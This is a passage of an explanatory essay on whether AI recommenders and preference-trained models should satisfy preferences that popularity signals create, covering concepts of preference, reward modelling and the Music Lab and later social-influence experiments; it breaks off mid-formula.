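# Should AI systems optimize for preferences that popularity signals create?

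## What popularity can change, and what it means to satisfy a preference

A popularity signal is any visible sign of what other people have chosen or approved, such as a download count, a chart position, a star average or a number of likes. People use these signals to choose songs, films, books and posts. Recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what each user sees on a music service or a social network, learn from those choices. Developers also tune generative AI systems, which write text or make images, on people's approval of the results. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have all faced versions of the question of what anyone gains when a system satisfies a preference that the system, or the popularity it displays, helped to produce.

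### The false-chart listener

Suppose a music service shows a new listener fifty songs by bands she has never heard of, ranked by downloads. The ranking is false. Someone has altered the numbers, and the song at the top, song A, really had hardly any downloads. She plays A because it comes first. She plays it again the next day, learns the words, and within a month she loves it. Song B sat near the bottom and she never played it. Had the chart put B first, she would have come to love B and would never have bothered with A. Meanwhile the service has learned from her plays, and every morning it puts on song A. She is delighted. (The case is invented, though the sociologists who ran the Music Lab experiments built song markets not unlike it.)

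The service has given her something she wants and enjoys, but we don't know how much she would have loved B. If she would have loved it just as much, the false chart didn't reduce her enjoyment, and any complaint she has is about having believed a lie. If she would have loved B more, she misses out on a little enjoyment every morning without knowing it. If she would have loved it less, the false chart gave her more enjoyment. Her record of plays is the same in all three cases, so the service can't use it to tell which is true. Even if it could, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether satisfying a created want makes a person better off at all.

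### Choosing, ranking and liking

Part of the trouble lies in the word "prefer". The philosopher Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, counts four main concepts of preference in ordinary English. One is favouring, as when a university gives some applicants a better chance of admission, and it has no bearing on songs. The others do:

- **Choice.** A person prefers x to y if she picks x when she knows that she faces a choice between them.
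- **Ranking.** She judges x to be better than y. A total ranking takes in every consideration that she thinks relevant.
- **Liking.** She enjoys x more than y.

On the first day the listener prefers song A in the choice sense. She probably also ranks it first, since she assumes that a song with so many downloads is good, but she hasn't heard it yet and so has no liking for it. A month later she loves A, but she has never heard B, so her enjoyment of A involves no comparison with B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats comparison as part of what a preference is, whereas loving a song is an attitude to one thing. "She prefers A to B" therefore sounds like a plain report of her taste, but it describes only her clicks and a guess about quality that she made from a false download count. If she found out that the chart was false, she would probably stop ranking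 A first, since she has no idea whether it is the best of the fifty songs, and go on enjoying it as before.

Economists have a method, called revealed preference, for working back from choices to a ranking. In its simplest form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, x counts as at least as good as y whenever the person chose x from some set that also contained y. If $C(S)$ stands for what she chooses from a set of options $S$:

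$$x \succcurlyeq y \iff x \in C(S) \text{ and } y \in S, \text{ for some } S$$

By this rule, the listener's first click "reveals" that song A is at least as good, for her, as each of forty-nine songs she has not heard. The method also assumes that the set of options determines the choice, yet she would have chosen B from the same fifty songs under a different chart. An economist can repair this by treating "A at the top" and "A near the bottom" as different options. Her choices are then consistent, but they no longer reveal a preference among songs. Alternatively, the economist can say that she wanted a good song and believed the chart was a guide to one. This second repair gives up the idea that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, and some economists refuse it because they hold that mental processes are not their business. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative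 evaluations*, accepts it and calls revealed preference theory untenable. The second repair seems clearly better for the false-chart listener, because we can't explain why the forgery worked without her belief about the chart.

### Preferences that come from inside the system

An endogenous preference is one shaped by the market, institution or system that also serves it. In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Bowles (1998) argues that markets and other economic institutions influence people's values and tastes. He contrasts this with a fiction that economics inherited from Thomas Hobbes, who proposed to consider people as if they had sprung up overnight like mushrooms, fully grown and without any dealings with one another. In that fiction, wants come first and markets then serve them. Anyone who ignores the influence of markets on preferences, Bowles argues, can neither predict the effects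 of a new policy properly nor evaluate them coherently. If the policy changes people's preferences, an evaluator who scores it by how well those preferences are met has to decide whether to use the preferences from before or after it.

Bowles was writing about institutions such as firms and labour markets, and deliberately left aside people who want things because others have them. The same concept covers that case well enough, and one of Bowles's distinctions applies directly. An institution can change what people do without changing their preferences, by changing their incentives and constraints. A changed preference still explains what they do in new settings, away from the institution that produced it. Suppose the listener moves to another music service that has no chart. If she searches for song A, the first service changed her preference. If she plays whatever is first on the new screen,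 the first service changed only her behaviour.

### Four things that popularity can change

"Popularity shaped her preference" can mean at least four things, and they call for different judgements.

Popularity can change what people try by changing exposure, meaning how often and how prominently they see an item. For example, a film service might put a row of its ten most-watched titles at the top of the screen. A viewer might start the first one because it is there, without having any opinion about whether popular films are good.

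Popularity can change what people believe is good without changing their tastes. A shopper sees two unfamiliar cookbooks, one with a far higher star average, and concludes that its recipes work. In the listener's case, suppose a great song is worth 10 to her and a dull one 2, and she gives any unknown song a 30 percent chance of being great. Playing one then has an expected worth of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. After seeing the chart, she gives song A a 60 percent chance, and its expected worth rises to 6.8. She now prefers to play A, although she values a great song no more than before. If she learns that the chart was forged before she plays the song, its expected worth should fall back to 4.4.

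**What people like.** Liking here means how much a person enjoys or values an item after trying it. Someone who hears a hit in every shop for a month may grow fond of it. People should give up a belief about quality when they lose the evidence for it, but fondness doesn't depend on evidence in that way and can remain after they discover that the chart was false. Not everyone agrees that this is a separate kind of change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in information, prices and income, could explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. The same entry suggests that changes of belief probably cannot account for every change of preference, and the listener's month with song A supports that doubt. She learned something about the song, such as its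 words, but it would be odd to say that this was all that happened to her.

A television series is worth more to an office worker whose colleagues talk about it at lunch. This is sharing value, the benefit that a person gets from an item because others also know or use it. In *Stardom and Talent*, the economist Adler argues that many artists have the talent to be stars, and that a few of them become stars because consumers need to consume the same art as other people. In Adler's account, people enjoy art more as they learn more about it, and they build up this knowledge, or "consumption capital", more easily when everyone else is discussing the same artist.

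A false chart can make a song popular and so give it the sharing value it lacked at first. On the day of the forgery, song A has none because hardly anybody knows it. But if the chart misleads ten thousand listeners, then a month later ten thousand people know the song, can sing it together and may go to see the band. A service that corrected the chart at that stage would take some of its listeners away from a song they really do share, which would not have happened if it had corrected the chart on the first day.

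### Evidence and conformity

Psychologists divide the influence of other people differently. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), define informational influence as influence to accept what one gets from another person "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to conform to another's positive expectations, meaning those that bring good feeling when fulfilled and alienation when not. The two often occur together. In the experiment that Deutsch and Gerard adapted from Solomon Asch, a student judges the length of lines after several confederates of the experimenter have announced the same wrong answer. The student has reason to think that they are trying to answer correctly, and also reason to fear looking ridiculous. But either influence can occur alone. A person can say what the group wants to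 hear without believing it, or accept an opponent's report as true without wanting to agree with the opponent.

The question of how good a song is has no right answer comparable to the length of a line. A download count can give a listener evidence about how much she will enjoy a song, but that evidence is good only to the extent that her tastes resemble those of the people who downloaded it. Normative influence depends more on who is watching. Deutsch and Gerard expected it to weaken when nobody can identify a person's judgement, so a chart ought to have little normative influence on someone listening alone with headphones, and more on someone whose profile shows friends what she has been playing. Some of this influence may remain even in private, since on their account people also hold expectations of themselves.

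The psychologists' two kinds of influence do not map neatly onto the four changes. Informational influence affects what people believe is good, while normative influence can change what they try and what they say they like without changing what they enjoy. Neither kind affects the viewer who starts the first film in the row because it is nearest. The office worker who watches a series for the lunchtime conversation need not fear anyone's disapproval, because the conversation is good in itself and the worker would miss it.

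### How AI systems learn what people prefer

A recommender has to cut an enormous catalogue down to a short list. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design. Moderators and filters first remove forbidden items, then a fast, rough algorithm picks a few hundred or a few thousand candidates from what may be billions of items. A slower model scores each candidate, typically by predicting how the user will react, and the system selects those with the highest scores. Many systems then rearrange the list, partly to add variety. The predicted reactions are forms of *engagement*, which Stray and colleagues define as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or others.

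The social network X is a current example. In January 2026, as CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) reported, the company released the code behind its main feed. In the documentation, updated that May, X (2026) describes a model that estimates from a user's history the probability that she will like, reply to, repost or click on each post, and also that she will block or report its author. The score is a weighted sum:

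$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Welcome actions have positive weights and unwelcome ones negative weights. Suppose the listener's music service gave a weight of 1 to finishing a song, 4 to saving it and −2 to skipping it. After her month with song A, the model might put the probabilities of these actions at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 1.8. For song B, which she has never played, it might estimate 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, for a score of 0.1. The service therefore gives her A, based on preference in the choice sense. This is normal. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that companies have largely dropped systems that use people's stated ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well.

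The score in the previous paragraph concerns only the next song, but reinforcement learning also takes later outcomes into account. The system acts, observes what happens, and receives a number called a reward, which is set by a rule for scoring outcomes called the reward function. It gradually adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. A common target is the expected value of $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where each $r$ is the reward at one step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Such a system might play the listener a song that she will skip today, if people who hear it tend to play far more music the next month.

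Researchers can also run the reasoning backwards and infer the rewards from the behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common assumption for doing so, known as Boltzmann rationality. People choose an option $c$ with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

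When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the best option more reliably. The formula allows only for random mistakes, whereas a chart that pushes everyone towards the same song has a systematic effect. A researcher who fitted the formula to the listener's clicks without adding a term for chart position would count the forged chart's effect as part of how much the listener likes song A.

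Developers of generative models make a similar inference from ratings. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and collect many such comparisons. Then they fit a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score $r$. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) names the Bradley–Terry model as one way to connect scores with comparisons. In this setting it amounts to Boltzmann rationality with two options:

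$$P(\text{people prefer answer 1}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Two answers with equal scores should each get half of the judgements, and an answer that leads by one point should get about 73 percent. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the generative model until its answers score highly. The ratings mix the senses of preference. Each one records a choice, which the rater may have made because they judged one answer to be better or because they found it more pleasant to read.

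All of these methods bear on *alignment*. In the 2024 journal version of their article, Stray and colleagues describe alignment as making AI systems carry out the intentions of their designers and users, even though nobody can specify the right action for every case. Much of the field has taken this to mean that a system is aligned with a person if it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this preference-matching view, partly because it is unclear what it requires once her preferences change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that it treats preferences as fixed and independent of the system, when the system helps form them. On the preference-matching view, the listener's music service is doing well because she wants song A in the morning and gets it. A rival service that had studied her taste and found, among the fifty songs,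 the one she would have loved whatever the chart showed could earn the same score.

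## How visible popularity decides which songs succeed

Whether the false-chart listener lost anything depends on what would have happened under a different chart. Real sales figures can't show that, because each new song enters the market only once. If someone suspects that a hit was lucky, a fan can always answer that it was what people wanted. In 2004, researchers at Columbia University began the Music Lab experiments, in which they ran one small music market several times with the same songs.

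### Eight histories of the same market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported two experiments with 14,341 participants in all, most of them recruited from Bolt, a website for American teenagers and young adults. On the Music Lab site, each participant saw a menu of 48 songs by little-known bands. Participants clicked on a title to hear the song, rated it from one star ("I hate it") to five ("I love it"), and decided whether to download it for free. They could then pick another song or leave.

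The site assigned visitors at random. A fifth went into an independent condition, where the menu showed only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started at zero, and nobody could see another world's counts. The worlds had the same songs and, because of the random assignment, similar audiences, so the counts must have caused any differences between worlds that were larger than chance would produce.

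One of the two experiments showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor, so the download count was the only sign of popularity. The other showed them in a single column, which in the eight worlds was sorted from most to least downloaded. Sorting therefore changed how prominent each song was, as well as what visitors could infer about its quality. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that, with the grid, a visitor had about a 20 percent chance of playing whichever song was then the most popular and about a 7 percent chance of playing a song of average popularity. With the sorted list, the chances were almost 50 percent and about 5 percent.

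### Inequality and unpredictability

Two measures carry the main results. Let $m_i$ be song $i$'s share of all the downloads in a world, and let $S$ be the number of songs. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the songs' success was:

$$G = \frac{\frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i - m_j|}{2 \times \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} m_k}$$

The numerator is the average gap in market share between two songs picked at random, and the denominator is twice the average share. $G$ is 0 if all songs do equally well, and about 0.98 if one song out of 48 gets every download. At 0.5, the average gap between two random songs equals the average share.

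In the independent condition, the coefficient was 0.24 in the grid experiment and 0.19 in the sorted-list experiment. In the worlds with visible counts, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 with the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 with the sorted list, so every sorted-list world was more unequal than every grid world.

The other measure, unpredictability, compares worlds with one another. For each song, Salganik and colleagues took the difference in its market share between two worlds and averaged this over all 28 possible pairs:

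$$u_i = \frac{\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|}{28}$$

Here $m_{i,j}$ is song $i$'s share in world $j$. A song with the same share in every world has a $u_i$ of zero. The average of $u_i$ over the 48 songs gives the figure for the whole market. *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) documents the public data, in which some songs scored far from zero. In the grid experiment, Ember Sky's "This Upcoming Winter" had 10 downloads in one world and 40 in another.

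The worlds would differ somewhat even without any influence, since two groups of 700 people never choose identically. To measure how much, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group at random into two halves, compared the songs' shares between them, and repeated this a thousand times. In both experiments the worlds differed from one another more than the random halves did (p < 0.01). Unpredictability was about 50 percent higher with the sorted list than with the grid, but this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The claim that stronger signals make success less predictable therefore has weaker evidence than the claim that they make it less equal. The two experiments also had different audiences, since 36 percent of participants were female in the grid experiment and 74 percent in the sorted-list experiment.

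Success depended partly on appeal. The most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did very well, though the rest could end up with almost any result. Averaged over all eight worlds, the songs' ranks hardly changed between the two experiments (a correlation of 0.93). But a band competes in only one world. Salganik and Watts calculated how well a record executive could have predicted market shares in a single sorted world, measuring error as the sum of the gaps between predicted and actual shares across all 48 songs. Guessing that every song would get an equal share gave an error of 0.77. Knowing each song's appeal from the independent condition reduced the error to 0.65, an improvement of only 16 percent.

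Salganik and Watts find it paradoxical that the more people use the information in download counts, the less the final chart reveals about their separate tastes. A count gives each visitor real and often useful information, but a visitor who follows it adds a download that largely repeats what the count already showed.

### An older audience

Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted-list experiment with 2,930 people to find out whether teenagers were a special case. They recruited most of the participants by emailing people who had taken part in an earlier, unrelated study. The sample was large enough for one independent group and two worlds. According to Salganik's data release, 63 percent of these participants were 25 or older, compared with 10 percent in the original sorted-list experiment. (The 2009 article lists the same percentages beside the wrong age bands.) The older audience played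 about twice as many songs as the younger one and liked them less, rating them 2.6 stars on average, compared with 3.3.

Success was again more unequal in the two worlds than in the independent group, whose Gini coefficient was 0.27, and about as unequal as it had been among the teenagers. It was also more unpredictable than in the independent group, though apparently less so than before. Salganik and Watts suspect the heavier listening explains the drop, because people who play seven songs are less likely to miss a good one. However, the estimate of unpredictability is rough because two worlds provide only one pair to compare.

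The winners changed with the audience. The songs' appeal to the older audience had a correlation of only 0.37 with their appeal to the younger one. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight younger worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two older ones. Success with one audience was almost no help in predicting success with the other. Compared with guessing equal shares, using the chart from an older world to predict a younger one would have cut the error by 2 percent, and using a younger world to predict an older one would have increased it by 3 percent.

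### Turning the chart upside down

In April 2005 Salganik and Watts began an experiment with false download counts, published as *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They first let visitors build up true counts. One world then continued from those counts, and two others started with them inverted. The most popular song, with 128 downloads, swapped counts with the least popular, which had 9. The second swapped with the 47th, and so on. Because the site sorted songs by downloads, the leading song also fell to the bottom of the page. The site then counted each new download accurately, so visitors' choices could gradually undo the inversion.

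Listeners undid some of the inversion. *Leading the Herd astray* projects the songs' eventual popularity ranking in each world and compares it with their appeal, using a rank correlation (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation was 0.82 in the unchanged world but 0.40 and 0.45 in the two inverted ones. The song that was most popular before the inversion recovered its position, but the second most popular did not.

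The false charts also shrank the market. The rows on participants, plays and downloads below come from Salganik's data release, and the last row is calculated from them.

| | True counts | Inverted counts, world 1 | Inverted counts, world 2 | No counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,015 | 2,014 | 1,970 | 3,997 |
| Songs played per person | 7.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Share of plays that led to a download | 20.1% | 17.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% |
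| Downloads | 2,898 | 2,197 | 2,160 | 5,089 |
| Downloads per person | 1.44 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.27 |

The inverted worlds had about a quarter fewer downloads than the unchanged world. Their visitors gave up sooner and downloaded a smaller share of the songs they played. They also did worse than visitors who saw no counts, which suggests that a sufficiently inaccurate chart is worse than none. The benefit of an accurate chart over none is less certain. Downloads per person were higher with true counts than without counts in three of the four Music Lab experiments, but slightly lower in the teenagers' sorted-list experiment (1.41 against 1.52).

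### Why every band would fake its numbers

Inverting the chart would help a band near the bottom. More people play a song at the top, some of them download it, and those genuine downloads stay on the chart after the false ranking is forgotten. This gives bands a reason to inflate their own counts, and Salganik's team guarded against it even though the bands were unknown and nothing was at stake but a research study. The site let each visitor add only one download to a song's count, and the team threw out the data of anyone who had heard of the experiment from one of the bands. Two bands had nevertheless linked to the experiment from their websites, and they removed the links when asked.

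A band can gain by faking its download count, but bands as a group lose if they all do it. In the experiment, the 48 songs averaged about 60 downloads each in the unchanged world and about 45 in the inverted worlds. Suppose two equally good bands would get 60 downloads each if both were honest and 45 each if both faked their counts. If only one faked, suppose it would get 90 and the other 20 (these two numbers are invented). Each band then does better by faking, whatever the other does. It gets 90 rather than 60 if the other is honest, and 45 rather than 20 if the other fakes. So both fake, and each gets 45 downloads instead of 60. Listeners also lose, because they find fewer songs they want to keep.

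The experiment probably overstates how much a market would lose in this way. Salganik and Watts reversed the whole chart, which is close to the worst possible distortion. If every band added the same number of false downloads, the order would not change, and if bands added random amounts, some good songs would remain near the top. Listeners might also learn to ignore the chart. They would then be like the visitors who saw no counts, who downloaded about 11 percent less than those who saw true ones. That would still be a loss, and no single band could prevent it by staying honest.

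### When a false lead fades

Salganik and Watts could not find out how long the songs' false popularity would last. They had to stop the experiment in August 2005 because they were about to present the results at a conference, which would reveal the deception. The sociologist van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that false leads usually fade, even when popularity strongly affects every individual choice.

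Take two options, A and B. Left to themselves, only 15 percent of people would choose A. By accident, the first people to choose come mostly from that minority, and 95 percent of them pick A. If those who come next balance their own preferences against the crowd, perhaps 55 percent of them will choose A, which is halfway between 15 and 95. The crowd has moved these people a long way, from 15 percent to 55. But 55 is less than 95, so A's lead shrinks. If the second group is as large as the first, A's overall share is now 75 percent, the next group faces a weaker signal, and A loses more ground. This is self-correction. For lock-in, A has to reach a point where it still has the majority and the next person is at least as likely to choose it as its record so far would suggest:

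$$P(\text{next person chooses A}) \geq \text{A's share of all earlier choices} > 0.5$$

It is not enough for the crowd to sway people. The crowd has to reproduce itself in full.

Self-correction can still be slow. Suppose that more groups of the same size arrive, and that A's share in each group is halfway between 15 percent and the overall share that group sees. A's overall share then falls from 75 percent to 65, 59, 54 and 51, and drops below half with the seventh group. The drops get smaller because each group is added to a longer record, which still includes A's accidental early lead. Bringing A down to 20 percent would take more than three hundred groups. A song with a false lead could therefore earn a lot of money before losing that lead, and van de Rijt accepts that people who can manipulate popularity signals may profit in the meantime.

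To see whether real crowds repeat the choices made before them, van de Rijt re-examined six earlier studies that had given an option an undeserved lead and measured how people then chose. The table shows some of the results. The lead is the share of earlier choices or ratings that favoured the option, and the response is the share of participants who then favoured it.

| Choice | Lead | Response |
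|---|---|---|
| Asch's line lengths, with every confederate giving the same wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same, with one right answer among them | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which of two urns a ball came from, with most earlier guesses wrong | 90% | 77% |
| Signing a petition with over a million signatures or one with under a hundred | 99% | 52% |
| Giving to a crowdfunding project with four early donations or one with none | 100% | 89% |
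| Rating one of two identical wines higher | 100% | 66% |
| Rating a wine with vinegar in it above an untainted one | 88% | 17% |

The response is smaller than the lead in every row, though only narrowly for the crowdfunding projects. In several rows the two options were equally good, so those rows can only show a lead fading, not a better option winning. Most of these studies also measured only one response to one signal. Van de Rijt extrapolated that the lead would have kept shrinking.

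The Music Lab data record every download in order, so Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how well each half matched the songs' appeal. In the grid experiment, the rank correlation rose in all eight worlds, from a range of 0.57 to 0.69 in the earlier half to a range of 0.73 to 0.81 in the later half. In the sorted-list experiment, it rose in seven of the eight worlds. In the remaining world it fell from 0.52 to 0.46, and a song that was not very popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that led all the other worlds. Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors chose worse because they faced 48 unknown songs with hardly any download counts, so they tried a few at random and missed the best ones.

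The better songs also gained after the inversion. Van de Rijt found 20 pairs of swapped songs in which the inversion favoured the less appealing song, and that song's false lead shrank in every pair in both worlds. Later visitors even downloaded the song moved from first place to last more often than the song that had replaced it at the top, though only by 75 downloads to 74 in one world. *Leading the Herd Astray* and van de Rijt disagree mainly about what would have happened next. The paper's 2008 projections left the songs far out of order, while van de Rijt expects that the correction would have continued.

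Self-correction of this kind concerns which song comes out ahead, and it doesn't mean that success is proportional to appeal. A slightly better song may still get three times the downloads, and its lead may be larger in one world than in another. Van de Rijt does not dispute that visible counts made market shares more unequal and less predictable.

### An experiment run to the end

To see how the process ends, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people online and gave them seven choices, each between two options, such as wallpapers, song fragments, works of art or film stars running for president. Without popularity signals, the weaker option in each pair got between 31 and 41 percent of the choices. In the main condition, the weaker option started with a false lead of more than 100 choices to fewer than 10, or about 93 percent of the total. The first hundred people to see these counts chose it about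 half the time, the next hundred chose it somewhat less often, and later participants consistently preferred the stronger option. By the end, the stronger option had the majority in all seven cases.

For a smaller group of participants, the program instead picked two earlier choices at random for each newcomer and offered only the options that those two people had taken. If both had taken A, the newcomer never saw B, and the program recorded another choice of A. Under this rule, exposure followed popularity exactly, and the weaker option locked in for two of the seven pairs, the elections and a set of environmental proposals.

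A short calculation shows how much the rule had lowered the bar. Let $x$ be A's share of past choices and $p$ the chance that a person who sees both options takes A. The next recorded choice is A if both links lead to A, or if the links lead to one of each and the person takes A:

$$P(\text{A}) = x^2 + 2x(1-x)p$$

This is larger than $x$ whenever $p$ is larger than one half. When everyone can see both options, a false lead of 93 percent lasts only if 93 percent of people go along with it. When exposure follows popularity, it lasts if slightly more than half of the few who have a real choice go along. In the two cases of lock-in, 54 and 55 percent of them went along, although only 40 and 31 percent of people had chosen those options without any signals. Van de Rijt concludes that bad things usually stay popular because something keeps people from trying the alternatives, and seldom because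 of an urge to imitate.

### Narrow leads

Some later experiments did produce lock-in even though everyone could see both options. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, a group that includes van de Rijt, trace the difference to how people respond when the lead changes hands. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that the next person chooses A, the option with less appeal, when A's share so far is $x$. One might expect $f$ to rise smoothly as the majority grows. But some people may care only about which option is ahead, and for them 51 percent is as good as 95. Then $f$ jumps as $x$ passes one half:

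$$f(x) = g(x) + \frac{M}{2}\,u(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the smooth part, $u(x)$ is $-1$ when A is behind and $+1$ when it is ahead, and $M$ is the size of the jump, which Gelastopoulos and colleagues call the marginal majority effect. They measure the appeal gap, $d$, by how much more likely people are to choose B than A when the two are tied, so $g(0.5) = (1-d)/2$. As soon as A has the slightest lead, the chance of choosing it is therefore

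$$\frac{1-d}{2} + \frac{M}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{M-d}{2}$$

If $M$ is larger than $d$, A's chance when just ahead is more than one half, so a narrow lead for A grows. Suppose people split 45 to 55 against A in a tie, so that $d$ is 0.10. If the jump $M$ is 0.16, being just ahead raises A's chance to 53 percent. A's share then grows towards 53 percent and can stay there if the rest of the curve is flat. If the jump is 0.06, A's chance is only 48 percent, and the lead disappears.

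Lock-in can also happen without a jump if the smooth part rises steeply enough. In a common S-shaped model of influence, however, the steepness needed for lock-in also drives almost everyone to the same option. A marginal majority effect, by contrast, can hold a worse option at 53 or 58 percent indefinitely, which looks like a close contest between two options that people like on their merits.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested this on three sets of data:

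- In van de Rijt's seven pairs there was no lock-in. Several of the pairs showed a clear jump, but the appeal gaps were larger.
- Macy and colleagues had asked Democrats and Republicans about 20 statements on social issues, telling each participant only which party had so far given a statement more support. For 19 of the 20, the party that was naturally less inclined to support the statement ended up supporting it more in at least one world.
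- Frey and van de Rijt had set 30 questions on geometry, art history and visual puzzles. *The marginal majority effect* counts 10 to 15 worlds of 100 people for each. The results were mixed.

Across all three, lock-in occurred for 27 of the 28 items where $M$ exceeded $d$ and 5 of the 29 where it did not.

That is an impressive score for such a simple rule, but two features of the data inflate it. Gelastopoulos and colleagues counted an item as locked in if the less appealing option was ahead at the end of any of its trials, and some of those leads might have disappeared in a longer trial. Also, most cases of lock-in came from the political experiment, where participants saw who was ahead but not by how much, so a narrow lead necessarily had the same influence as a large one. The quiz questions are better evidence, because participants could see the actual counts and often still reacted sharply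 to which answer was ahead.

The rule covers only choices between two options, and a chart of 48 songs has no halfway mark. Something similar may happen at the top of a sorted list, where one extra download can move a song into first place, and nearly half of all visitors try the song there. Van de Rijt points out that neighbouring songs on a list get nearly equal exposure, which lets a better song climb one place at a time. A label that only one item can have, such as "number one", would test self-correction more severely than the Music Lab menu did.

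### What the independent condition measures

Salganik and colleagues called a song's share of downloads in the independent condition its "quality". By 2009, Salganik and Watts were calling it "appeal" instead. The difference matters to any claim that a false chart made the wrong song win. Visitors in the independent condition chose what to play from the names alone, so a band with a dull name could have low appeal whatever its music was like. Half of these visitors played at most one song, so they couldn't compare songs, and half downloaded nothing.

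These people were independent of one another's choices on one website, but not of culture. A teenager in 2004 had already spent years hearing music on radio and television and through friends' recommendations. If she liked a song because it sounded like hits she knew, the popularity of those hits had partly created its appeal. This fits well with the low correlation between the younger and older audiences, which is hard to explain if each song has one true quality. So when a world's chart drifted back towards appeal, it drifted towards tastes that this audience already had, which Music Lab could not reset when it restarted the market eight times. Those tastes may themselves have been endogenous preferences, formed by an earlier market with its own charts.

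The choice of songs also limited what the experiment could show. Salganik's team sampled about 200 bands from a music website, dropped 51 because they were already too well known, and ended with 48 whose members had answered an email and agreed to take part. Nobody knows whether a song of exceptional appeal would have risen from the bottom of a false chart, or how long that would have taken.

### Bigger markets and stronger signals

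Salganik and colleagues regarded their signal as weak and expected influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory. Visitors saw a number beside a title, could take part only once and could not discuss the songs, whereas a real hit comes with advertising, reviews and conversation among friends. Salganik and Watts also asked what would happen with 48,000 songs instead of 48. A neglected song can recover only if somebody tries it. In the sorted-list experiment, even a song in the middle of the chart had a 5 percent chance of being played by each visitor, or about 35 plays in a world of 700 people, but in a catalogue a thousand times larger most songs would get none.

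More visitors alone might not have changed how unequal the songs' success was. The Gini coefficients had settled before the Music Lab experiments ended. In the mathematical model that Borghesi and Bouchaud fitted to the results in *Of Songs and Men*, inequality hardly changes as the number of listeners grows from 700 to 70,000, but it does depend on how strongly each listener responds to the others.

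*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) applied the multiple-world design to votes on "ganimals", AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals. As in Music Lab, votes were more concentrated in worlds where people could see each creature's popularity, and different worlds developed different favourites. Layout again had an effect, with votes more unequal when the site scattered the creatures in a cloud than when it listed them, though not on every measure of inequality.

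All of these experiments used a fixed catalogue, but in a real market musicians also watch the charts. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made images as well as choosing them. Each of 1,008 people saw 12 small black-and-white images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the result to the collection for later participants to work from. Some of them could also see how often earlier participants had picked each image, and this feedback constrained innovation. If that holds for music, charts affect which songs get written as well as which existing songs succeed, and correcting for the appeal of existing songs would not account for those that were never written.

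*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026) reran the Music Lab design with agents built on large language models, AI systems that produce text, in place of human listeners. It used 48 songs and 17 parallel worlds for each model, and found that the agents were prone to both herding and runaway cascades. The study compares each model's choices with and without visible counts, and adds a measure that Music Lab lacked, a statistical distance called Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Gini coefficient shows only how concentrated success is, so it is the same whether the most appealing song takes half the market or the least appealing one does. Kullback–Leibler divergence also registers which songs have gained. It would have detected the 2005 inversion at once, whereas swapping the counts of 24 pairs of songs doesn't change the chart's Gini coefficient.

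## Whether popularity changes what people like or only what they try

The download counts in the Music Lab experiments changed which songs people downloaded. They may have done this only by changing which songs people played, or a high count may also have made the same song sound better.

### Playing a song and keeping it

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) argue in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* that the download counts affected only what people tried. They model a Music Lab world as a series of listens. In each, a visitor picks a song to play and then decides whether to download it.

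The first step depends on the song's name, its place on the screen and its download count:

$$P(\text{play song } i) = \frac{V_i\,(\alpha A_i + D_i)}{\sum_k V_k\,(\alpha A_k + D_k)}$$

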